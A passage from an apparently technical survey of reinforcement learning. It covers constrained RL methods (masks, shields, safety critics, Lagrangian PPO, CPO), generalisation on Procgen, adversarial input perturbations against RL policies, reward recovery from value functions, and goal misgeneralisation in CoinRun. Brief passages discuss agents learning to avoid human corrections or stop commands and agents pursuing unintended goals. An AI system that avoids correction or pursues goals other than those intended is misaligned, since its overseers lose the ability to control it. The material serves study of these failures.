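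| 14 | 0.00 | 23% |
| 18 | 1.22 | 88% |

When the probability falls below 25%, the penalty is still far above 1, so the probability keeps falling. By the time the probability has climbed back to 25%, the penalty is zero, so nothing stops it from rising further. The 18 policies before the last row take the risk 25% of the time on average, but few of them are individually close to 25%.

The usual convergence guarantees for these methods cover only this average. Lu and colleagues explain that to deploy it, engineers would have to store every intermediate policy and pick one at random, and the one they pick could break the limit badly. According to Moskovitz and colleagues, averaging the networks' weights instead doesn't work for deep policies.

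The same swings appeared in a simulated walker trained to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The average over several runs looked stable, which hid the problem. The walker's behaviour after training therefore depended on when training stopped.

Researchers have found two kinds of remedy. Moskovitz and colleagues use *optimistic* gradients, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. This anticipates the next change and bends the cycle inwards. They show that both the policy and the price need this correction, so engineers can't just add a better price rule to a standard algorithm. The other remedy adds an entropy bonus for the policy and sometimes also pulls the price towards zero. Each price then has one best policy, which changes smoothly with the price, as in the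 softmax column above. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that the latest policy converges under a version of either remedy.

Lu and colleagues tested a method of the second kind on a task much like the worked example, where the best policy takes one action 30% of the time and the other 70%. Their method settled on the best policy, while an ordinary penalty-adjusting method was still oscillating after 1,000 updates. Their proofs cover policies stored as tables or built on fixed features, but not deep networks.

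### States that look alike, and opponents

An agent may also need to randomise because it can't see everything that matters. In the corridor of identical squares, the best policy chose right 59% of the time, since always choosing the same direction was wrong in some square. The agent may likewise need to randomise against an opponent who predicts its choices.

Leike and colleagues tested the effect of opponents in a task called friend or foe. The agent enters a room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In one room, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In another, a foe puts it in the box the agent seems least likely to choose. In the third, the placement is random. If the agent chooses the left box with probability $p$ and the foe has learned this, the agent finds the reward with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, which is highest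 when $p = 0.5$. With the friend, the probability is $\max(p, 1-p)$, so the agent should always choose the same box.

Leike and colleagues trained agents separately in each room. A2C learned a random policy and did almost optimally in all three. Rainbow did well with the friend and, in most runs, with random placement. Against the foe, it learned to walk into the wall between the boxes and wait for ε-greedy exploration to push it left or right. All its randomness came from this exploration, which was gradually reduced during training, so the same strategy worked reasonably well at first and then failed. By the end of training, ε was 0.01. With four directions to choose from, the agent made a random sideways move about once in 200 steps, but episodes lasted at most 100 steps.

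A2C's success depended on Leike and colleagues tuning its entropy bonus and discarding the worst quarter of all runs. They discarded runs partly because A2C's entropy occasionally collapsed. When that happens, an explicit policy becomes nearly deterministic, and an opponent can predict it as easily as a greedy one.

Rainbow failed because it selected actions greedily and its noise faded. A softmax over action values might have done better, because it chooses each box half the time at any temperature when the two estimates are equal, but Leike and colleagues didn't test one. The need to randomise also depends on what the agent can observe. If the agent could see the foe's record of its past choices, it could work out where the reward was and go straight there.

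### Where each kind of limit acts

Telling an agent how close it is to a limit doesn't make it stay within that limit. In another task by Leike and colleagues, the agent controlled a robot that had to cross an island without entering the water, which would destroy it. The agent received the robot's distance from the water at every step. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Neither algorithm used the distance as a constraint.

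Engineers can build the limit in at several points.

| Method | Value-based agent | Policy-based agent | Actor-critic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Omits forbidden actions from the comparison | Sets their probabilities to zero | Restricts the actor's output and the critic's targets |
| Shield | Replaces the chosen action | Replaces the chosen action | Replaces the actor's action |
| Safety critic | Adds a second set of values, for risk | Adds a critic that must keep running | Adds a critic beside the one for return |
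| Price on cost | Subtracts priced cost values before comparing | Subtracts priced cost from the return | Subtracts priced cost from the advantage |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Has no direct counterpart | Restricts each update | Restricts each update, using critics' estimates |

Masks, shields and safety critics can restrict the agent's choice of action at every decision, including after training. A penalty or a constrained update affects only what the agent learns, so neither can block an unsafe action once the agent is deployed.

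### Masks

A mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. With an implicit policy, the program picks the action with the highest value among those that remain. The learning target must also use the highest value among permitted actions only. Suppose the next state offers a forbidden action worth 10 and a permitted one worth 6, with no immediate reward and a discount of 0.9. The Q-learning target is 9.0 without the mask and 5.4 with it. If the target omits the mask, the agent learns to seek states that seem valuable mainly because of an action it can never take.

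For an explicit policy, the program sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the others to add up to 100%. If three actions have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the mask removes the first, the others rise to 60% and 40%. Training has to use these rescaled probabilities, because the agent used them to choose its actions when the data was collected.

Adding a mask after training is riskier. If a policy takes its most likely action 99.9% of the time and the other two 0.09% and 0.01%, masking the first leaves a 90:10 split between the others. That split barely affected the return during training, so it may be poor. A greedy agent would take the action with the second-highest value estimate. A tester can at least inspect that estimate, though it may also rest on little experience.

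A mask can't block a harmful action that is missing from its list of forbidden actions. Some actions are hard to recognise as harmful: driving onto an icy slope may be harmless on the first step and impossible to undo on the second. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an action as safe only if some policy can keep the system within its limits from then on.

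### Shields and safety critics

A *shield* checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. This check doesn't depend on how the agent chose the action, so the same shield can protect agents from any of the three families. As with other overrides, whether the agent learns to work around the replacements depends on its learning target. Traditional shields need a formal rule and a model of the environment accurate enough to check the rule in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that this restricts such shields to known environments or simple rules.

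Their own method, RECREG, also works when the environment is unknown. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. A *safety critic* estimates that probability. At each step, the program applies this rule:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of taking that action and following the backup policy from then on.
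3. If the risk is below the threshold for that step, the agent takes the action.
4. Otherwise the backup policy acts instead.

The thresholds for all steps must add up to no more than the total risk people accept. For a 1% risk over a 100-step episode, each step could have a threshold of 0.01%.

RECREG's safety critic doesn't discount future violations, so each one has the same weight whenever it happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, an accident that is certain to happen in 50 steps would count as a risk of only about 0.5%. RECREG can also enforce rules about sequences, such as "don't enter the ward after handling waste until you have washed", by adding a small record of past events to the state.

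Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the rule keeps total risk within its limit if the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the program checks each threshold correctly, which a learned critic may not do. Their tabular experiments agreed with the theory. A version for deep networks reliably reduced violations compared with similar methods, but its guarantee requires a well-calibrated model of the environment.

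Errors in a safety critic can be more dangerous if the agent searches through many actions. Suppose 100 unsafe actions have higher estimated returns than any safe action, and the critic has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it approves at least one. A value-based agent that takes the highest-valued approved action will then take an unsafe one. An explicit policy that proposes one action at a time gives the critic fewer chances to be wrong, but training can gradually shift its proposals towards the unsafe actions that the critic approves.

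### Prices, constrained updates and the benchmarks

Lagrangian PPO applies a changing price to cost in an actor-critic agent. It trains one critic for reward and another for cost, and gives PPO the combined advantage

$$\hat{A} = \hat{A}_r - \lambda \hat{A}_c$$

If an action has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.4, the update makes it more probable when the weight on cost is 1 and less probable when the weight is 2.

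*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) has no long-running price. It extends TRPO by limiting predicted cost in each update:

$$\max_\pi L_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_c(\pi) \leq d, \quad \overline{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi) \leq \delta$$

$L_r$ is TRPO's prediction of the new policy's return, $L_c$ is the matching prediction of its cost, and the bar marks an average over states. If the old policy is already over budget, the update concentrates on reducing cost. The method needs action probabilities that it can change in small steps, so it suits explicit policies. But the predictions come from samples, so the real cost can still exceed the budget.

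Lagrangian PPO has not reliably kept to its limits in recent tests. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested it on a simulated car that has to reach a target. Over six runs, it had a violation rate of 20.8%, a catastrophe rate of 13.2% and a mean cost of 36.1. Adding signals from a vision-language model made no detectable improvement, with figures of 19.8%, 12.7% and 34.7. *SteinGate* (2026) also found that Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO stayed above the cost limit.

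*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained methods, including Lagrangian PPO, with ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks. It used three levels of difficulty, ten runs per setting and a cost budget of 25. No method was best in every task, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

Tomilin and colleagues counted an agent as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25, so a safe agent may have gone well over 25 in some episodes. They trained every agent for 500 million steps. The car was trained for only one or two million, which may be too few for the penalty weight to settle.

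Several of the other methods in CRAX change how the agent responds to the budget. One uses a controller that reacts to trends in cost as well as to its current level. Another, Sauté, adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations. Over a series of decisions like the one in the worked example, even a deterministic policy could then take the risk every fourth time. CRPO doesn't use a penalty weight. It takes a step to raise reward if estimated cost is within the budget and a step to lower cost if it isn't. In the worked example, with steps of 0.1 in the preference and exact cost estimates, this would keep the probability of taking the risk within about two percentage points of 25% once it got there, because no penalty carries over from earlier steps to push it further.

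All seven constrained methods train explicit policies, so the benchmark can't show whether explicit policies keep to limits better than implicit ones. CPO wasn't one of the seven, but it is still a standard comparison elsewhere, for example in *CSPO* (2026), a newer method designed partly to reduce oscillation and return to the budget faster.

Another problem is that removing a policy's randomness can change its cost, and the tests with the car used deterministic actions. If the budget in the worked example were 0.6, the best policy would take the risk 60% of the time. An agent that always chose that policy's most probable action would take the risk every time and exceed the budget, even though the trained policy had met it exactly. With the original budget of 0.25, the same change would mean the agent never took the risk, so it would be perfectly safe but useless.

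### Filters that project actions

When actions are continuous, a filter can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training an actor with such a *projection* filter. In the environment version, the filter counts as part of the environment, so the critic learns the value of the action the actor proposed. In the policy version, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The critic learns the value of the filtered action, and the program calculates how changing the proposed action would change the filtered one.

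Both versions suffer from *action aliasing*, where the filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so they all bring the same return. Suppose the return from a torque $a$ is $10 - (a-1)^2$, torques above 2 are unsafe, and the actor proposes 5. The filter applies 2, for a return of 9. Proposals of 4 or 6 would also give 9, so these returns don't show that the actor should lower its proposal towards 1, which would give 10.

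In the environment version, an accurate critic is flat above 2, so its slope at 5 is zero. In the policy version, the critic's slope at the filtered action is −2, which points in the right direction, but the update multiplies this slope by the rate at which the filtered action changes with the proposal, which is zero. With several action dimensions, the actor can still move along the boundary of the safe set, but not back across it.

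Aliasing does more harm in the policy version, because the filter itself always makes the gradient zero. In the other version, the learned critic is rarely perfectly flat, and the small slope left by its errors can move the actor back. Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions with TD3, which has a deterministic actor, on four control tasks. The policy version did slightly better on a pendulum but clearly worse at balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy and navigating around obstacles, and several of its runs failed to converge.

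With A2C, the two versions made identical updates. A2C uses a state-value critic to score the actions it has drawn and never calculates a slope through the filter. A2C and TD3 both have explicit policies, so the difference between the versions depends on how the critic trains the actor. An implicit policy might avoid the trap. An agent that compared the values of all torques in the example would find a value of 10 at a torque of 1 and 9 at every torque above 2, so it would choose 1.

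In the environment version, the usual fix is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposal and the filtered action from the reward. With a weight of 0.1, a proposal of 5 that is 3 away from the filtered action reduces the reward by 0.9, and the penalty's slope pushes the actor back towards the safe range. The policy version can use the distance as an extra loss for the actor, but this pushes proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that forecasts future penalties and can help move the actor's proposals inside the set. This penalty critic worked better than the extra loss on three tasks, and the extra loss worked better on navigation. In every task, at least one of these two methods matched or beat the environment version with penalties, but the policy version took 3 to 12 times as much computing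 time.

These repairs matter for safety as well as for return. The actor stuck at 5 looks harmless in every test with the filter. If the filter fails or is removed, the actor applies a torque of 5, and the return drops from 9 to −6. A penalty makes the actor less dependent on the filter, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid corrections. Engineers who want an agent to be indifferent to human stop commands therefore shouldn't penalise it for them in the same way.

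### Can operators change a limit without retraining?

An agent that stores reward values $Q_r$ and cost values $Q_c$ separately is easy to adjust if it makes only a single decision. Operators can change $\lambda$, the weight on cost, and a greedy agent will immediately choose the action with the highest $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ under the new weight. This works because the cost of each action doesn't depend on anything the agent does later.

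It can fail in longer tasks because cost values, like reward values, depend on the policy they were learned for. Suppose a robot can take a long road, with a reward of 5.5 and no cost, or a short road that leads to a crossing. At the crossing it can rush, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or wait, for a reward of 6 and no cost.

With a penalty of 5 per unit of cost, the robot learns to wait at the crossing, so it stores a predicted reward of 6 and a predicted cost of 0 for the short road. Operators then lower the penalty to 2. The robot takes the short road, still predicting a cost of 0 because it learned that value under its old policy of waiting. But at the crossing, rushing is now worth 8 and waiting 6, so it rushes and incurs a cost of 1.

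Tightening the limit causes a different error. At a penalty of 2, the robot learns to rush, so its stored values for the short road, 10 for reward and 1 for harm, assume rushing. If operators raise the penalty to 5, the robot values the short road at 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 and takes the long road, which is worth 5.5. Taking the short road and waiting would have been worth 6. This mistake loses reward but causes no harm, so in this example raising the penalty without retraining is safer than lowering it.

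Lu and colleagues' method reflects the same dependence. It treats each new price as a new task and updates the policy for it. After finding the final price, it updates the policy further to suit that price. Changing the price, like repairing a critic, has no effect on an actor until training resumes. A value-based agent responds at once, but it may be using forecasts for a policy it no longer follows.

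A safety critic like RECREG's is easier to adjust because it estimates the risk of taking one action and then following the backup policy. Changing the risk threshold doesn't change the backup policy, so operators can tighten or loosen the threshold without retraining the critic, provided its estimates are accurate. Loosening the threshold is the main danger, because the agent may then enter states it previously avoided, where the critic has little training data.

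## How does each kind of agent behave on unfamiliar or altered inputs?

Agents with implicit policies and agents with explicit policies both fail badly on inputs that differ only slightly from their training data. Published comparisons don't settle which kind fails less, because the agents in them also differ in how they explore, reuse data and select actions. The best reason to expect a difference is that predicting return requires details of a situation that aren't needed to choose the right action.

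Training adjusts a network's outputs, whether action values or preferences, to fit the states in its data. In other states, the outputs depend on how the network happens to generalise.

### A bridge moved by one cell

In another of their gridworlds, Leike and colleagues had agents cross a lake of lava by a bridge. They trained Rainbow and A2C on a single map, then tested them on maps where the bridge was one cell higher or lower. Agents earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, so reaching it in ten steps would score 40. Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

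The 6-point gap is weak evidence that implicit policies are more robust, because the two agents also differed in other ways. Rainbow learned from a buffer of old transitions and explored with ε-greedy selection, while A2C learned from fresh data and used an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. Leike and colleagues also tuned the two separately and discarded the worst quarter of runs.

The failure has more to do with training on a single map than with either algorithm. On one map, a memorised series of moves earns as much reward as a rule for detecting and avoiding lava, so training didn't favour the rule for either agent. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent could also cope with the change by staying as far from the lava as possible. In Sutton and Barto's cliff example, Sarsa learned to leave a margin like this because of its learning target, while Q-learning learned a route along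 the edge. If the edge moved by one cell and both agents repeated their usual moves, Q-learning's agent would go over it, but Sarsa's might not.

### New levels of the same game

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games that tests generalisation on a larger scale. A program generates as many levels of each game as researchers want, with different layouts and backgrounds, so they can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The results show that an explicit policy doesn't prevent memorisation. PPO overfitted small sets of levels in almost every game, and sometimes needed 10,000 training levels before it did as well on new levels as on those it had trained on. When the training levels always came in the same order, agents became competent at the first several but learned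 almost nothing that helped when the order was random.

Cobbe and colleagues also compared PPO with Rainbow. PPO was much more consistent across the games, though Rainbow did significantly better in several. They trained and tested both agents on the full range of levels, so the comparison measures how efficiently the agents learn, not how well they handle unfamiliar levels. The two agents used the same kind of image network but different discounts, 0.999 for PPO and 0.99 for Rainbow. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at PPO's discount and less than 1% at Rainbow's. Rainbow also learned almost nothing until Cobbe and colleagues changed its default method of averaging gradients.

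*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, because it trained both PPO and DQN on 200 levels of each game with the same image networks and tested them on new levels. The paper aimed to compare networks, and it found that a small change to the network had a large effect. Averaging each of the network's final feature maps, instead of passing on every number in them, raised PPO's score on new levels by 17% with 35% fewer parameters. We can therefore learn little about the effect of how the two families store their policies from a comparison in which they use different networks. Even with matching networks, the DQN agent differed from PPO in its replay buffer and its learning rate.

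*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) compares a new value-based method with PPO on unseen Procgen levels. It takes PPO's scores from the original Procgen paper, so differences in code and tuning could explain any gap. An agent may also play a new level skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal, a failure that scores miss and the next section discusses.

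### One trained policy, two scores

The method of selecting actions during a test can affect the results more than the differences researchers are trying to measure. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO on eight Procgen games and tested each resulting network twice on the same unseen levels, once sampling actions from the policy and once always taking the most probable action. The table gives average returns over six runs for four of the games.

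| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same trained agent scores either five times as much as random play or half as much, depending on how it chooses actions. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action works slightly better than sampling. Because the effect differs between games, no single correction would convert scores under one selection rule into scores under the other.

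An agent that always takes the most probable action can do worse than random play if it gets stuck repeating a failing move, because random play would eventually try something else. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but didn't isolate its effect. Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. If three identical "left" actions have probabilities of 15% each and "down" has 20%, the most probable action is "down", although the policy favours going left by 45% to 20%. Adding up the probabilities of identical actions before choosing one still gave scores below random play in Miner and Heist, so this wasn't the main cause. Keshari trained the agents for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount, and a nearly deterministic policy would show less difference between taking the most probable action and sampling from the policy.

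Differences in how agents select actions complicate comparisons between PPO and DQN. Keshari checked the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects and found that eleven tested agents on unseen levels, all sampling actions for their policy-gradient agents. Trumpp and colleagues' code samples actions for PPO but picks the highest-valued action for DQN. These are the natural choices for each method, but they mean that a difference in scores reflects both the selection rule and how each agent stores its policy.

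Keshari's results give little support for the idea that an explicit policy spreads its probabilities more evenly when it can't handle an input well. With cut-offs that Keshari chose, high entropy marked six of the eight games as doubtful, but sampled policies clearly beat random play in five of the eight, including Miner, one of the games marked. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from choices between actions with identical effects. Good scores on familiar levels are no better a guide to how an agent will do on new ones. In Heist, longer training raised the return on training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not improve it on new levels.

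Researchers could make a fairer comparison by training PQN and PPO on the same levels, with the same network and amount of data, then testing each with both sampled and greedy actions. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) describes PQN, a value-based method with no replay buffer or target network that learns from many copies of the environment in parallel, as PPO does. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) examines both methods and suggests that the differences in how the two learn come largely from their loss functions, but it studies training rather than behavior on unfamiliar inputs. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here trains and tests the two methods this way, so their results can't be attributed to the implicit/explicit choice.

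### Values need details that actions don't

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why learning values could make an agent generalise worse. In Ninja, a Procgen game, the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, but one has a black background and takes 24 steps, while the other has a blue background and takes 50. The right action is the same in both, but with a discount of 0.99, the first screen is worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one.

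The arrangement of objects doesn't show how long the level is, so a network can predict these values only by memorising details such as the background colour. PPO usually has one network for both the actor and the critic, so the features it learns for predicting values also affect its actions. Those features may be misleading in a new level with a black background.

Earlier work had found that when the actor and critic have entirely separate networks, the actor learns badly even on its training levels. Predicting values would have helped its network learn useful features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the actor's network to predict advantages instead, in a method they called DAAC. An advantage compares actions in the same state, so it depends much less than a value does on how many steps remain. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the actor's network so that it's hard to tell from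 its features which of two screens came earlier in an episode.

Each method trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 games, with ten runs per game. The table's scores are scaled so that PPO gets 100. PPG is an earlier method that partly separates the actor from the critic but still uses value prediction to train the actor's network.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
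| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on its training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC did best on new ones. A further experiment on four games comes closest to isolating the cause. When DAAC kept its separate networks but its actor network also had to predict values again, scores on new levels fell.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on different numbers of Procgen levels, from 200 to 10,000. The agents that did better on new levels were worse at predicting values. This fits their argument but is weaker evidence for it, because training on more levels could cause both effects by making the values harder to memorise and showing the agent more variety.

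All these agents have explicit policies, so the experiments don't compare the two families. They suggest that training one network to both choose actions and predict values is risky. Engineers can avoid this in an actor-critic agent, but a value-based agent uses its value predictions to choose actions. Rainbow's network estimates state values and advantages in separate branches, but the branches share the layers that process the image. If the argument is right, having an implicit policy should make value-based agents more prone to this kind of overfitting.

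DAAC's critic still memorises its training levels. This no longer harms the actor, but the critic's forecasts may be wrong in a new level, where it can't estimate how far away the goal is. A safety critic that must keep running after training could have the same weakness, which would make its risk estimates least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

### Is a policy simpler than a value function?

*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) repeats a common view that a policy is often easier to express than a value function using the same features. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) proves this for a constructed family of tasks in which the agent sees a logic circuit and picks one node to compute at each step. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the circuit's output is 1.

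For example, suppose a circuit has five nodes, with node 1 fixed at 1 and node 2 at 0. Node 3 is (node 1 AND node 2), node 4 is (NOT node 3), and node 5, the output, is (node 1 AND node 4). Computing the nodes in order gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, so the return is 1. If node 2 is fixed at 1 instead, the results are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the return is 0. The best policy for both circuits is to compute the lowest-numbered node that is still unknown. However, the value of the starting state is 1 for the first circuit and 0 for the second, and predicting it requires working out the whole circuit in advance.

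With a thousand nodes, the policy is still that one rule, but the value may depend on a thousand calculations. Feng and Zhong show that a network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the optimal policy for circuits of any size. If a widely held conjecture about computation is right, no such network can represent the optimal values.

A greedy agent doesn't need the optimal values, though. A network that scored the next node 1 and every other node 0 would always choose correctly, even though its value estimates would be wrong for every circuit that outputs 0. Any network that computes preferences for an explicit policy could also supply the scores for a greedy policy that always takes the most preferred action, so implicit policies are no harder to represent. The difficulty comes from Q-learning's target, which trains the scores towards the true values even where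 simpler scores would lead to the same actions.

Policies aren't always simple, either. In another of Feng and Zhong's tasks, the agent gets a logical formula and can either give up for a reward of 0.5 or try to make the formula true for a reward of 1. To make the right first move, it has to know whether the formula can be made true, which is a famously hard problem. The optimal policy and the optimal values are therefore both hard to compute.

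In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) construct a task with two actions and a state that is a single number between 0 and 1. Its rules are very simple, but at a discount of 0.9 the best policy divides the range into 2,048 pieces, and the optimal value function is a fractal. They also show that, with two actions, a greedy policy has at most twice as many pieces as the value function it is based on, so a simple value function can't produce a very complicated policy. The policy can still be simple when the value function is complicated.

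These results concern what a network can represent, but an agent can still learn the wrong rule when its network could represent a simple correct one. In the lava task, a small network could surely represent the rule "cross where the bridge is", but both agents failed to learn it.

### Small changes to the input

Some altered inputs look normal to people but mislead a network. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games while a program made small, deliberately harmful changes to the agents' input images. All three did much worse. In many cases, changes too small to show up in an ordinary image file cut the return by half or more. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) also found that very small changes easily misled A3C on Pong.

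DQN was more vulnerable than TRPO and A3C, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues gave all three the same network architecture, which makes this comparison better controlled than most. However, DQN learned off-policy from a replay buffer and always took the highest-valued action, while TRPO and A3C trained stochastic policies. DQN's greater vulnerability could therefore come from its greedy action selection, because a small change can reverse the order of two close values. Testing DQN with a softmax over its action values, and the other two with their most probable actions, would help separate the effect of action selection from that of the training method.

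The sample was also small, with at most three agents for each game and algorithm, sometimes only one, and each result averaged over ten episodes. Huang and colleagues found that input changes designed to mislead one agent often misled another trained with a different algorithm, though usually less. The agents therefore share much of the weakness, and keeping an agent's weights secret doesn't fully protect it.

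Huang and colleagues suggest including altered images in training as a defence. In principle, this could work for either family. Engineers could penalise an explicit policy for giving different action probabilities on the original and altered images, and a value-based agent for giving different action values. Unlike CHAIN's penalty, this one needn't prolong errors in the value forecasts, because altering the image doesn't change the true values.

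The engineers would have to choose which alterations the agent should ignore. If they left out moved bridges, the agent could still walk into the lava. If they included too many alterations, the agent might ignore small details that matter, such as the ball in Pong, which is only a few pixels wide.

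## Does a value function show what the agent is pursuing?

Here, an agent is *pursuing* an outcome if it acts to reach it even when circumstances change, as a robot does if it still finds its charger after someone has moved it. A value function forecasts return, so it shows what an agent is pursuing only to the extent that the agent acts on that forecast. An agent with an implicit policy always acts on it, but an actor may not. In at least one experiment, an actor and its critic favoured different places.

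### From values back to rewards

Suppose an outsider has the can-collecting robot's optimal action values and knows how its environment works, but hasn't seen its reward function. Rearranging the Bellman optimality equation gives the reward for each action:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

When the battery is low, the calculation goes like this.

| Action | Action value | Discounted value of what follows | Recovered reward |
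|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 12.41 | 12.41 | 0 |
| Wait | 12.17 | 11.17 | 1 |
| Search | 11.29 | 11.79 | −0.5 |

Recharging has the highest value but brings no reward. The subtraction shows that its value comes entirely from the rewards for what the robot does next. The outsider might have thought from the values alone that the robot was pursuing electricity.

The −0.5 for searching is the average of a reward of 2 for collecting two cans and a rescue penalty of −3, each received half the time. The outsider can't recover those two rewards from their average. A robot that lost 10 for every successful search and gained 9 for every rescue would have the same action values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, if the dynamics are known, action values determine the reward except for how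 the reward for an action is divided among the possible next states.

The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. If a better battery cuts failed searches to one in ten, the average reward for searching becomes 1.5 under the real reward function and −8.1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward inferred from action values can be wrong by any amount wherever the dynamics differ from the original dynamics. This problem disappears if rewards depend only on the state and action, not on the next state.

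Policies reveal less than action values do. Even when its temperature is known, a softmax policy doesn't show the overall level of the action values in each state, so it can't rule out *potential shaping*. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. If $\Phi$ is 5 for a high battery and 0 for a low one, recharging earns 4.5 instead of nothing. The robot's softmax policy stays the same, so someone who saw only that policy couldn't tell whether anyone was rewarding the robot for recharging.

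A greedy policy shows only which action has the highest value in each state. A robot that received a reward of 1 for searching when its battery was high or recharging when it was low, and nothing for collecting cans, would act just like the original robot.

| What the outsider knows, besides the dynamics | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Action values | How it divides among possible next states |
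| Softmax policy and its temperature | The same, plus any potential shaping |
| Greedy policy | Anything that keeps the same actions best |

The first row also holds for the action values of a known policy that isn't optimal, so a critic like SAC's could in principle reveal as much as Q-learning's values. PPO's critic stores only state values, and $V^\pi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$ is the average reward for the actions the policy takes in $s$. When this robot's battery is high, that gives the reward of 2 for searching but not the reward for waiting, because the robot never waits in that state.

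### Why learned values fall short

Real networks store approximate values, and the subtraction magnifies their errors. If each value may be off by 0.5 (only about 4% in this example), the recovered reward may be off by 0.95, which is enough to confuse one can with no cans.

The gap between the recovered reward and the true one is, on average, the TD error that training is meant to reduce. On familiar data, the reward recovered from a well-trained network is therefore roughly the one the engineers wrote, which they already know. They would learn something new only from unfamiliar situations, where the recovered reward depends on how the network generalises.

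Those numbers are hard to interpret. The offline robot described earlier had never searched on a low battery, and its network estimated the value of doing so at 15. If the best value on a high battery is 13.8, the recovered reward is about 2, as if a search earned two cans even when it ended in a rescue. The robot might have learned to pursue rescues, or it might be wrong about how often they happen. We can't tell which from the value alone, because a value function combines how rewarding outcomes are with how likely they are.

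Even a perfectly recovered reward may not match what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. If engineers had added a small reward to encourage recharging, the subtraction would correctly recover it, even though nobody wanted a charged robot for its own sake.

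### The coin and the wall

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to reach the wrong outcome. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

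The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But during training, going right and going to the coin had produced the same return, and the agent had learned to go right.

The agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

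Even without this variety, the agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. That might suggest a weak attraction to the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a small advantage of this kind could instead come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

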